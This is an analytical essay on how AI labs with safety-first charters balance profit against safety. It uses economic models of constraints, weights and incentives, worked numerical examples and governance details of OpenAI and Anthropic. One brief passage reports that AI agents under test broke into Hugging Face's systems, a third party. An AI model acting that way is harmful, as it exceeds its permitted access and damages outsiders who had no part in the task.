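# Goals, constraints and multiple objectives in AI firms whose charters put safety first

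## Firms that promise safety first, and the terms economists use for them

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies compete for customers, investors and computing power, much like other technology companies. Both also have founding charters (certificates of incorporation, trust agreements, published statements of principle) in which they promise to develop AI carefully and for the good of humanity.

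Large sums now depend on how the companies reconcile those promises with their business. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its value that day at about $2 trillion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't meet these commitments without a great deal of revenue.

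An economist who wants to predict what a firm will do starts with its objective, the thing its decision-makers try to make as large as possible. For an ordinary company, the textbook objective is profit. A firm that puts safety first is probably not maximising the safety of its own products alone, since it could do that by training no models. OpenAI's founders wanted to train leading models because they thought safety advocacy without them would achieve too little. If the charters mean anything, such a firm is not maximising profit alone either. Latsonas (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, asks whether OpenAI can save "both humanity and its shareholders".

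### What the charters put first

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also stated, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which ranks the public above investors and staff. OpenAI put the mission above its own market position too, saying that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Money appears in the Charter only as the "substantial resources" OpenAI expected to need. When OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in 2019, it said it had designed the new company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors".

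The certificate that OpenAI's for-profit company adopted in October 2025, as quoted by CNA, has the same mission, with a clause about conducting or funding AI research. But the mission now takes priority in fewer decisions. Directors of the older company had a primary duty to advance the mission above all else, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out before it went through. Under a rule OpenAI agreed with the state of California, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". On everything else they balance the mission against other interests. How much the change weakened the mission's priority therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. The price of a subscription presumably doesn't,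 but a release date could be both a safety question and a commercial one. Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security issues".

Anthropic's wording has changed less. In its 2021 certificate the company undertook to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity", and CNA quotes the same words from the certificate as amended in May 2026. The clause does not rank one goal above another. Brian Israel, as Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the company's legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". In its listing documents Anthropic warned investors that the board might not resolve conflicts in their favour, which is much weaker than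 a promise to resolve them in favour of safety.

The two companies would also judge success differently. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the goal. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI could therefore in principle fulfil its mission by standing aside at the right moment, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could fulfil its purpose that way.

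None of these statements of purpose contains the word "safe", although the companies are known for putting safety first. OpenAI did use the word in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed. In them, OpenAI spoke of helping the world "build safe AI technology" and of pursuing its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison found the phrase about financial return still there in 2021. The later documents address safety through the word "responsibly", the rule for OpenAI's directors, and the longer commitments in the 2018 Charter.

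### The legal forms, by date

- **2015:** OpenAI begins as a nonprofit, and files its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) as a corporation without stock.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple, under the nonprofit's control.
- **2021:** Anthropic starts as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected.
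- **2023:** Anthropic sets up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake and will come to elect a majority of its board.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit keeps control and a 26% stake, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq, still a PBC, at $83 a share.

OpenAI started with no shareholders and moved in stages to ordinary stock, while Anthropic had shareholders from early on and added a body with some power to check them.

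### Safety that pays and safety that costs

A lab would do much of its safety work anyway for commercial reasons. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' letters wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential information and not invent facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument for years. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports a version of it, that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities help to avoid disaster. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* offers some evidence of customers' concerns. It draws on a survey of 820 decision-makers, in which 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucination (invented facts) as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

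Those are harms to the buyer, and buyers will pay to avoid them, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in the test, and imposed costs on it. Amodei spoke of externalities when he explained to TIME why Anthropic needed an unusual legal form, and gave the autonomy of AI models and national security as examples.

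A little notation makes the boundary exact. Let *x* stand for everything a lab does for safety: testing time, staff, computing power, requests that its models refuse. As *x* rises from zero, profit rises too, because reliable models sell and because lawsuits and fines are expensive. Beyond some point *x₀* the next bit of safety costs more than it brings in. The safety level *s* is the effort past that point,

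*s* = *x* − *x₀*,

and π(*s*) is the profit that the lab earns at each level. By construction π is highest at *s* = 0 and falls from there.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a lab would earn most by releasing a model on 1 March, and that holding it back for *s* more weeks of tests leaves a profit, in millions of dollars, of

π(*s*) = 100 − *s*².

One week costs $1 million, four weeks cost $16 million and ten weeks cost the whole profit. The first week costs little because a smooth profit curve is nearly flat at its top. A lab can therefore be slightly safer than its customers demand for almost nothing, so a small voluntary effort is poor evidence that a firm is willing to make sacrifices.

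The law can move *x₀*. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, the safety rules it published in May 2026, so complying with those rules is part of *x₀*. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework contains promises that Not For Private Gain could not find in the newer document, such as a promise to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. If that is right, a costly decision to keep such a promise would count towards *s*. When a law pushes a lab past its commercial optimum, the lab is already beyond the flat top of the curve, so even its first voluntary step costs it a meaningful amount of money.

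Nobody outside a lab can observe *x₀*, which makes *s* hard to measure. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That computing power is part of *x*, but a lab interested only in profit would also have used some of it for safety, and the figure doesn't show how much.

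Both companies emphasize the region where safety and profit rise together. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". Anthropic's prospectus told investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This is correct up to *x₀* but false by definition past it. Anthropic seems to know this, because the same filing warned that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests even in the long term. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and fairly sympathetic reading, concludes that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A firm that is selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so the document's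 tone probably reveals little about later conduct.

The three views disagree about cases where *s* is greater than zero. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, saying that the real test comes if and when public benefit "becomes costly".

### Constraints, weights and the people who choose

A constraint is a condition that every acceptable choice must meet, whatever it costs the objective. Amodei stated one on the day of the listing. Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence in their safety, and would not bend to business pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. (Zvi's reading of the prospectus is less absolute: he took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier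 on its own.)

In the invented example, a constraint might be a rule requiring at least four extra weeks of tests. A lab that cares only about profit and obeys the rule will wait exactly four weeks and earn $84 million. The shadow price of the rule is the profit the lab would gain, per week, if the rule were relaxed slightly. At four weeks, this is the slope of the curve, 2*s*, or $8 million a week. In practice, such a price comes from what Israel described to TIME as "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model. He also said that more time for tests gives the safety researchers more confidence. A high shadow price gives someone in the company a strong reason to argue for three weeks of tests instead of four.

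A weight is a rate of exchange, the amount of one good that a decision-maker will give up for a unit of another. OpenAI used the language of weights in its 2026 principles when it imagined periods in which it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", a line that caput, in *Their principles*, quotes with some scorn. Suppose a lab has no rule about testing but values each extra week at $8 million. It will choose *s* to make

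100 − *s*² + 8*s*

as large as possible, and the answer is again four weeks. To an outsider who sees only the release date, this lab and the rule-bound one look identical. They come apart when the profit curve changes.

The algebra treats a lab as one person. Real companies have founders, directors, trustees and investors who may want different things, and the law affects whose wishes count. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. In STVP's *Corporate structure for ethical AI* (2024), a recorded talk at Stanford, a speaker from Anthropic gave the example of a future "Claude 7" that the company did not yet think safe. The speaker said that directors of an ordinary corporation who held it back would run a much bigger risk of trouble with their shareholders than Anthropic's directors would.

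Control rights are the power to make decisions that no contract or charter has settled in advance. Anthropic's co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and the LTBT elects four of the seven directors, so buyers of its listed stock cannot outvote the co-founders or the LTBT. Control rights matter more in these companies than in most because the word "responsibly" leaves so many decisions open. For example, a charter cannot specify how many weeks of testing a future model will need, so whoever holds the control rights will have to decide.

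### Three views of the same firm

Economists have three ways to describe a firm that promises safety first. On the constraint view, the firm maximises one thing, usually profit, and safety limits its choices. On the weighted-objectives view, the firm values both profit and safety and trades one against the other at some rate. On the service view, the firm exists to provide a service, here safe and beneficial AI, and needs revenue only to do so. "Service view" is a convenient label for an idea with several names. Writers on nonprofits and public services, for example, refer to mission-driven organisations or to firms that maximise output instead of profit.

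Anthropic's language fits all three. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is a constraint. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form gives the board "latitude to weigh" different interests, which implies weights. The prospectus has a capitalised "Company Purpose", developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, which appears 42 times according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Amodei's message on the day of the listing fits that purpose too, since he presented the money raised as strengthening the company's resolve to do the right thing. These differences need not be hypocrisy, since a chief executive addressing the public and a lawyer drafting for a court have different jobs, and seven founders may not all think alike. Quotations therefore will not settle which view is right, but the company's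 behaviour might, especially when a rival releases sooner and each week of testing costs more.

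## One objective, with safety as a constraint

The constraint view starts from an ordinary company, in which managers work for owners who mostly want money. Safety limits how the managers may earn it. Someone who cares a great deal about safety can hold this view, because a limit that nobody may trade away could protect the public better than a preference that managers might set aside in a bad year.

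### Friedman and Jensen

The best-known statement of the view is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), which argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish. Usually that means making "as much money as possible" within the basic rules of society, among which he counted both law and "ethical custom". Elrick and Thies note that the famous wording about increasing profits appears only once in Friedman's writings, as the headline of the 1970 article. His own sentence, which he took from a 1962 book, adds that a business must stay within "the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. Ethical custom is a looser standard than those rules, and Friedman didn't spell out which customs he meant.

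One of his examples closely matches the definition of *s*. He objected to executives who spend more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies. He argued that they are spending other people's money, so in effect they tax the owners and decide alone how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected them to do this. They may also do it badly, since running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on problems such as inflation. The doctrine therefore implies *s* = 0 for a company whose owners want only money and where ethical custom requires nothing beyond the law.

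But Friedman says an executive's duty is to do what the owners want, and owners can want to earn money under a safety rule. A delayed release is hard to call a tax on Anthropic's new shareholders, who were warned before they bought that the board might not side with them. Friedman's point about expertise is also weaker here, because AI safety is much closer to an AI lab's business than inflation is to a manufacturer's. His practical warning holds up better. He expected shareholders to fire an executive who gave up profits for a social purpose, and customers and employees to leave for less scrupulous firms. The co-founders' votes and the LTBT protect Anthropic's managers from outside shareholders, but a charter can't stop customers from leaving.

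Michael Jensen, a financial economist, criticised stakeholder theory, the theory that managers should serve everyone with an interest in the company. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless the two always rise and fall together. The invented lab earns $100 million if it releases at once and $84 million if it releases after four more weeks of tests. Suppose its owners tell the manager to maximise both profit and safety. The early release is more profitable and the later one is safer, so the instruction doesn't tell the manager which to choose. Jensen thought this was bad for accountability as well as for decisions, since a manager who can defend either choice never has to answer for a poor one. He proposed "enlightened value maximization", in which managers pay attention to all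 stakeholders but settle conflicts by asking what raises the long-run value of the firm.

Jensen accepted that this rule can fail society where there are externalities, and he left those to governments. The harms at issue when *s* is above zero are mostly externalities. Where no government has regulated these harms, a lab that sets its own floor supplies the constraint Jensen expected from governments.

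Jensen's argument counts against owners who don't state the rate of exchange between profit and safety, but not against weights as such. A manager who knows that a week of testing is worth $8 million can add profit and safety into a single number and maximise that. Setting a minimum level of safety also gives the manager an instruction they can follow.

### The floor and its shadow price

Let *f* be the lowest safety level the firm will accept. On the constraint view the firm's problem is to

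maximise π(*s*) subject to *s* ≥ *f*.

*Goals and Constraints*, a chapter in a book on management control, treats problems of this form as clear-cut. If someone has specified the objective and the constraints, and a suitable algorithm exists, the manager only has to follow it.

With the floor *f* at four weeks, the invented firm earns 100 − *f*², or $84 million. The shadow price, usually written λ, is the rate at which profit rises as the floor is lowered, here $8 million a week. Lowering the floor to 3.9 weeks raises profit by $0.79 million, or $7.9 million per week, and with smaller steps this rate approaches 2*f*, which is 8.

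There is a second way to reach the same number. Remove the floor, and instead charge the firm λ for every week by which it falls short of four. It then maximises

100 − *s*² + λ(*s* − 4).

The slope of this expression is −2*s* + λ, which is zero at four weeks only if λ = 8. So the shadow price is also the fine per week that would make a pure profit-maximiser choose the floor voluntarily. If the floor were at zero, which the firm would choose anyway, λ would be zero.

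A fine of $8 million a week and a floor of four weeks lead to the same release date but work differently. A firm that faces a fine compares it with the gain from releasing early, and pays if the gain is larger. A firm that obeys a true constraint doesn't make this comparison, because a release after three weeks isn't among its options. It waits four weeks whether λ is $8 million or $18 million. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon counted the set of available alternatives among the constraints that "are not themselves the objects of rational calculation". Most people rule out some options in the same way. An honest engineer, for example, doesn't work out how much money an earlier release would make before refusing to fake test results.

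The shadow price is still useful for other decisions. Suppose the floor requires a safeguard that takes four weeks to build, and a team thinks it could build an equally good one in three. Releasing a week earlier would raise profit from $84 million to $91 million, so the firm should be willing to pay the team up to $7 million. An advantage of the constraint view is that it gives a profit-seeking firm a reason to make safety cheaper but doesn't allow it to reduce safety.

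### Safety frameworks read as floors

AI companies have published rules that look a lot like constraints. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set security and deployment measures for each level. If Anthropic couldn't put the measures in place in time, it would pause training more powerful models. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several fields, including cybersecurity. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

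Both companies were promising, roughly, not to release a model unless these safeguards existed, even if the model would earn an unusually large amount of money. More capable models needed stronger safeguards, so the constraint on a lab depended on which models it chose to train, and it could avoid the cost of extra safeguards by not training a more capable one.

Outsiders can check a floor more easily than a weight. For a floor, they need to know which safeguards the rule required and whether those safeguards were working on the release date. Checking a weight also requires knowing what the lab gave up. If a lab waits four weeks and an auditor believes that waiting costs *s*², the auditor will conclude that the lab values a week of testing at $8 million. If waiting really costs 2*s*², the right figure is $16 million. The lab knows its costs far better than the auditor does, so it can defend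 almost any release date by saying that another week would have been too expensive.

The advantage shrinks when the rule itself needs judgement. It is easy to check whether a safeguard is switched on, but harder to decide whether a model would substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon, and the lab often runs the tests that decide it. *Structuring the situation* (2023), a review of research on goals in organisations, describes another drawback of measurable rules: when organisations turn a broad goal into a number, decision-makers tend to focus on the number and neglect the rest of the goal. A lab could pass every test in its framework and still miss a danger that nobody had written a test for.

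A floor also gives the firm no reason to do better than the minimum. In the example, a fifth week of testing costs $9 million, and a firm that maximises profit gains nothing from it. Research in the Carnegie School, which grew out of work by Simon and his colleagues, suggests that real organisations often behave like this. Managers set an aspiration level for each goal, look for something to change when performance falls below it, and mostly leave things alone otherwise. *Structuring the situation* counts well over 200 studies of how organisations respond to such shortfalls. Most concern profitability, but a few found that organisations improved their safety after accidents. This pattern is worrying for AI safety if the first serious accident could be very large.

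The one exception is when test results are noisy. A firm that badly wants to avoid breaking its own rule will then aim somewhat higher than the rule requires, but only far enough to leave a margin for error.

### Simon on goals and constraints

The constraint view assumes that we can tell the objective from the constraints. Simon (1964) doubted this in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*. He argued that an acceptable decision has to meet a set of requirements, each of which is a constraint, and that the choice of which one to call the goal is largely arbitrary. When it isn't arbitrary, this is mainly because the chosen requirement motivates the decision-maker or because it guides the search for options, which are then tested against the other requirements.

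In a later paper on rationality, Simon used the example of finding the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Cost looks like the goal and nutrition like a set of constraints, but a parent with a fixed budget could instead look for the most nourishing diet the money will buy. Both approaches might lead to the same diet.

The same reversal works for the invented lab. If it is told to maximise profit with at least four weeks of testing, it tests for four weeks and earns $84 million. If it is told instead to maximise testing while earning at least $84 million, it also tests for four weeks. So the slogans "profit subject to safety" and "safety subject to solvency" sound different but describe the same decision when the minimums are set to match.

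The two labs behave differently when there is extra profit. Suppose a new contract adds $20 million to profit regardless of when the lab releases, so that it earns 120 − *s*². The lab that maximises profit still waits four weeks and earns $104 million, so its owners get the windfall. The lab that maximises testing needs only its $84 million, so it waits six weeks, and the public gets the windfall as extra testing. If "solvency" means merely not making a loss, the gap was already large before the contract, when the second lab could have tested for ten weeks.

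A lab's starting point also affects which options it considers. A lab that starts from profit will think up products and check whether each is safe enough, while one that starts from safety will think up ways to reduce danger and check whether it can afford them. The two may never consider the same list of plans, even if they would accept exactly the same ones.

In ordinary companies, profit seems to guide much of the search. *Structuring the situation* reports very substantial support for the idea that profitability acts as a "master switch", with firms changing all sorts of things when it disappoints. Yet the tradition that Simon founded doesn't require this. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, an entry in an online catalogue of theories, summarises his account as saying that producers treat profit as a constraint and give priority to other goals once they have earned enough.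 Whether an AI lab works like that is an empirical question that the word "constraint" in its documents won't settle.

### Who may move the floor

A more serious difficulty is that the companies write their own safety frameworks. Suppose a profit-maximising firm can choose *f* afresh before each release. It earns 100 − *f*², which is highest when *f* = 0, so it will choose no floor. If a firm with this choice keeps a floor of four weeks, the floor doesn't explain its behaviour. Either the firm values safety for its own sake, which the constraint view leaves out, or something makes the floor hard to lower.

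Defenders of the view can reply that a public commitment is hard to weaken. A company that weakens a published promise may lose customers who relied on it and employees who joined because of it, and critics can compare the old and new versions. The law adds a small deterrent. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Breaking the current framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute leaves the company largely free to write a weaker one.

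How much protection this gives depends on whether the cost of weakening the promise is fixed or grows with each week removed. Suppose the invented firm would lose $10 million in goodwill by weakening the promise, whatever the size of the cut. Cutting the floor from four weeks to three would gain only $7 million, so the firm won't make a small cut. But removing the floor altogether would gain $16 million, so it will do that. If it would instead lose $6 million for each week removed, the firm will cut one week and then stop, because at three weeks the shadow price has fallen to $6 million.

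So a public commitment can hold a floor in place, but only while the gain from lowering it is smaller than the loss, and a firm under a true constraint is not supposed to make that comparison. If a firm keeps its promise because customers would punish a retreat, then to that extent customers are rewarding its safety effort, and part of what looked like *s* belongs to *x₀*, the safety effort that pays for itself.

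How much a company loses by lowering its safety floor may also change over time. In Carnegie School research, managers adjust their aspiration levels based on their own past results and those of their peers. If companies adjust safety floors in a similar way, each will find it easier to lower its own after a rival has done so, and customers and staff will have fewer stricter companies to move to. Establishing whether AI companies have rewritten their frameworks under pressure would require examining their record.

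A firmer solution is to take the decision away from people who profit from a lower safety floor. A legislature can do this by fixing a minimum standard. A company can attempt it by giving independent trustees a say. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy went partway by requiring the board to approve changes after consulting the LTBT. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but trustees who also elect most of the board may not need a veto. The floor could then be a true constraint for the firm's managers, while the trustees would still have to choose where to set it by deciding how much profit an extra week of testing is worth.

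## Several objectives weighed against one another

When trustees set a safety floor by asking how much profit an extra week of testing is worth, they are already weighing safety against profit. The weighted-objectives view extends this weighing to the whole firm. Its defenders think that the people who run companies want several things at once, including profit.

### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March of the Carnegie School made the classic case for this in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, treats this as one of their key ideas. A firm is a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who gain from staying together but disagree about what the firm should do. Managers can't settle every disagreement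 with money, so they also make promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a dean who wins over a majority of a business school's faculty by promising to favour some subjects over others. An AI lab's safety framework may be partly a promise of this kind, made to researchers who would otherwise leave.

An AI lab might have four teams. The research team wants computing power for the next model, the safety team wants time to test the current one, the product team wants to release it, and the finance team wants enough revenue to pay for the computers. According to Cyert and March, such a firm never fully settles its conflicts. They called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict", and *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists it among the main concepts of their theory. Each team has its own aspiration level, and managers attend to whichever goal has fallen short.

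Suppose the safety team insists on at least four extra weeks of tests, and the finance team on at least $90 million of profit. The invented lab earns $84 million if it tests for four extra weeks and $91 million if it tests for three, so it can't satisfy both teams. It might test for three weeks after a disappointing quarter and for four after an accident, without anyone deciding which team was right. If a new contract adds $20 million of profit, the lab can test for four weeks and still earn $104 million, which satisfies both teams. Spare money lets a firm pursue goals that would otherwise conflict without ranking them, so the teams' agreement in a profitable year is weak evidence of what they would do when money is short.

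Cyert and March also expected teams to slant the information they pass on, and their colleagues to discount it. Product teams have reason to exaggerate the harm from a delay, as safety teams do with dangers. Even a chief executive with settled priorities may therefore choose badly.

This theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any series of decisions, since we can always say that the managers' attention had moved. But it does predict that safety effort will rise after safety failures and fall after financial disappointments, even when neither the danger nor the cost of reducing it has changed.

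### Stated weights and shifting ones

Economists who want sharper predictions usually assume a stable weight. The firm's problem is then to

maximise π(*s*) + *ws*,

where *w* is the weight on safety. For the invented lab, the slope of this expression is −2*s* + *w*, which is zero at *s* = *w*/2. A weight of $8 million a week therefore leads to four weeks of tests, as before:

| Extra weeks of tests | Profit ($ million) | Value placed on the tests ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
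|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 91 | 24 | 115 |
| 4 | 84 | 32 | 116 |
| 5 | 75 | 40 | 115 |

A stated weight gives the manager the decision rule that Jensen found missing. The rule doesn't need to be very precise, because misjudging the best date by a week lowers the total by only $1 million.

If nobody states the weight *w* in advance, a manager can justify any release date, from no extra weeks to five, by picking a value between 0 and 10 afterwards.

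Shifting weights also waste money when everyone is honest. Suppose the lab has two models with the same profit curve. One team values a week of tests at $4 million and tests for two weeks, while the other values it at $12 million and tests for six. Their eight weeks of tests cost $4 million + $36 million = $40 million. If both had used a weight of $8 million, each would have tested for four weeks, and the same total would have cost $16 million + $16 million = $32 million. So a lab whose priorities change with each disappointment pays more than it needs to for the safety it gets. Even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to want a stated weight, since the lab could spend the $8 million it saved on more tests.

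Companies may avoid stating a fixed weight between profit and safety because it would amount to publishing a price for harm to strangers. A more principled worry is that, with a fixed weight, a large enough gain in profit will justify almost any cut in safety. If each delay cost ten times as much, the lab would test for less than half a week. Anyone who finds that unacceptable for the gravest risks can set a minimum level of safety and use the weight only to decide how far to exceed it.

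### Owners who would accept less profit

Friedman thought that managers should do what a company's owners want, which is generally to make as much money as possible. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept the first claim but dispute the second. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some of them pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

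In their model, each owner gives some weight to damage done to other people. Call this weight *m*. An owner with *m* = 0 ignores the damage, and one with *m* = 1 counts a dollar of it as heavily as a dollar of profit. A company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or earn $100 and cause none. An owner will vote for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60*m*,

which means *m* must be above 5/6. The same reasoning gives a source for *w*. If a week of tests prevents $10 million of expected damage to outsiders, an owner with *m* = 0.8 will value that week at $8 million.

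Friedman's followers would say that the company should earn the $150 and let its owners repair the damage out of their dividends. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separable from the business, as charitable giving is, but not when the harm is tied to production and nobody else can cheaply undo it. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the sort used in mass killings. Shareholders who care about those killings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control.

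In their pollution example, a company earns $150 in profit from the dirty option and $100 from the clean one. If an outsider could undo all the damage for $40, the owners should choose the dirty option, pay for the repair and keep $110. If the repair would cost more than the $50 difference in profit, say $55, they should choose the clean option.

Some of the harm AI may do looks separable by this test. If a model puts people out of work, taxes or gifts can replace at least part of their income, and a nonprofit that owns shares in a lab could use its returns in this way. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is harder to repair, because money can pay for the clean-up but can't make stolen data secret again. No amount of money can repair an accident or attack that kills many people. Donors can reduce such risks in advance, such as by paying for vaccines or academic research on safety, but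 they can't test an unreleased model unless the lab lets them, and they can't delay its release. The gravest AI risks therefore seem mostly inseparable, and for those risks "earn now, give later" is a poor argument for *s* = 0.

If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a lab that holds back may prevent very little damage, and *w* should fall accordingly. Hart and Zingales consider two competing companies and ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but they leave the question open. They also point out that fierce competition can make restraint cheaper, since a company with little profit left has little to lose by stopping.

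Some owners appear to want less profit. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including pressure for actions that may lower a company's market value. Managers sometimes talk this way too. Zingales (2019), in slides also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, discusses whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and quotes Ed Stack, who ran the company: "I don't really care what the financial implication is". Taken literally, Stack's statement describes a constraint, because someone weighing two goods has to care how much of one they give up for the other.

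Shareholders' concern for others may still not affect what the company does. Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to damage only when they feel responsible for it. Suppose most shareholders of the clean company would vote to keep it clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it, planning to switch to the dirty option and earn $150. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. Nobody gains by paying $150 for a dirty company and cleaning it up to earn $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", though they concede that American takeover rules now limit it.

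Hart and Zingales's remedy is to let shareholders vote on broad policy questions. That would do little at Anthropic, where the co-founders' single share outvotes everyone who buys the listed stock. They also mention unequal voting rights as another way for a founder to protect the clean option, with governance problems of its own. Under that arrangement, *w* depends mostly on the founders' consciences and much less on other shareholders' views.

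### Rewards for the work that managers can measure

An owner who has chosen a weight still has to get employees to act on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the case where an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers.

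Suppose an engineer at the invented lab divides her week between product work, which her manager can measure, and safety checks, which the manager can't. She is willing to work 40 hours for a fixed salary and split them as instructed. Let the value of her work be her product hours multiplied by her safety hours, so a product without checks is worth nothing. An even split gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400.

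Now the lab adds a small bonus for each hour of product work. Every hour she moves from checks to the product earns her money and takes no extra effort, so she moves them all. She may even work 45 hours because of the bonus, but the lab then gets 45 × 0 = 0, so it would do better to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any such case in which the unmeasured task is essential. The result holds even if the employee doesn't mind risk, so it explains fixed salaries without the usual assumption that workers dislike uncertain pay.

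The example is extreme because the engineer doesn't care at all how she spends her hours. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus depends on the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus can increase work on both. For instance, fixing a product's bugs may make its safety checks quicker to run.

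Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary businesses. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure, as the theory predicts. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties. AI labs differ from these businesses in many ways, but the measurement problem is probably worse there, because labs can easily count revenue but not the accidents that safety work prevented.

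Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A lab could pay commission to its sales staff and fixed salaries to its safety researchers. Dividing the work is less effective for the release decision, where the same people must consider both revenue and danger.

They also describe rules as substitutes for incentives. An employer who can't measure an activity well enough to pay for it can instead forbid activities that compete with it. This makes it harder to test the constraint view against the weighted-objectives view. Owners who trade profit against safety may still give their staff a flat rule of four weeks, because a rule is easier to enforce than a trade-off. A strict rule inside a lab is therefore weak evidence that its owners treat safety as a constraint.

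Paying staff in shares has mixed effects. At the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, an employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company would hold about $20 million of stock, and a 1% rise in the price would be worth $200,000 to them. Most engineers can't move the price by themselves, so their shares probably do little to change how they spend an ordinary afternoon. The few people who decide when to release a model can move it, and they have more reason to hurry. (Shareholding staff can also matter as a group when people fight over control of the company.)

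The best defence of shares draws on another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, that people look after an asset better when they own the returns from it. An employee with shares loses money if an accident ruins the company's reputation. But shares reward safety only up to *x₀*, beyond which shareholders have a financial reason to oppose more of it. And since a share can't be worth less than nothing, its owner loses no more from a catastrophe than from an ordinary bankruptcy.

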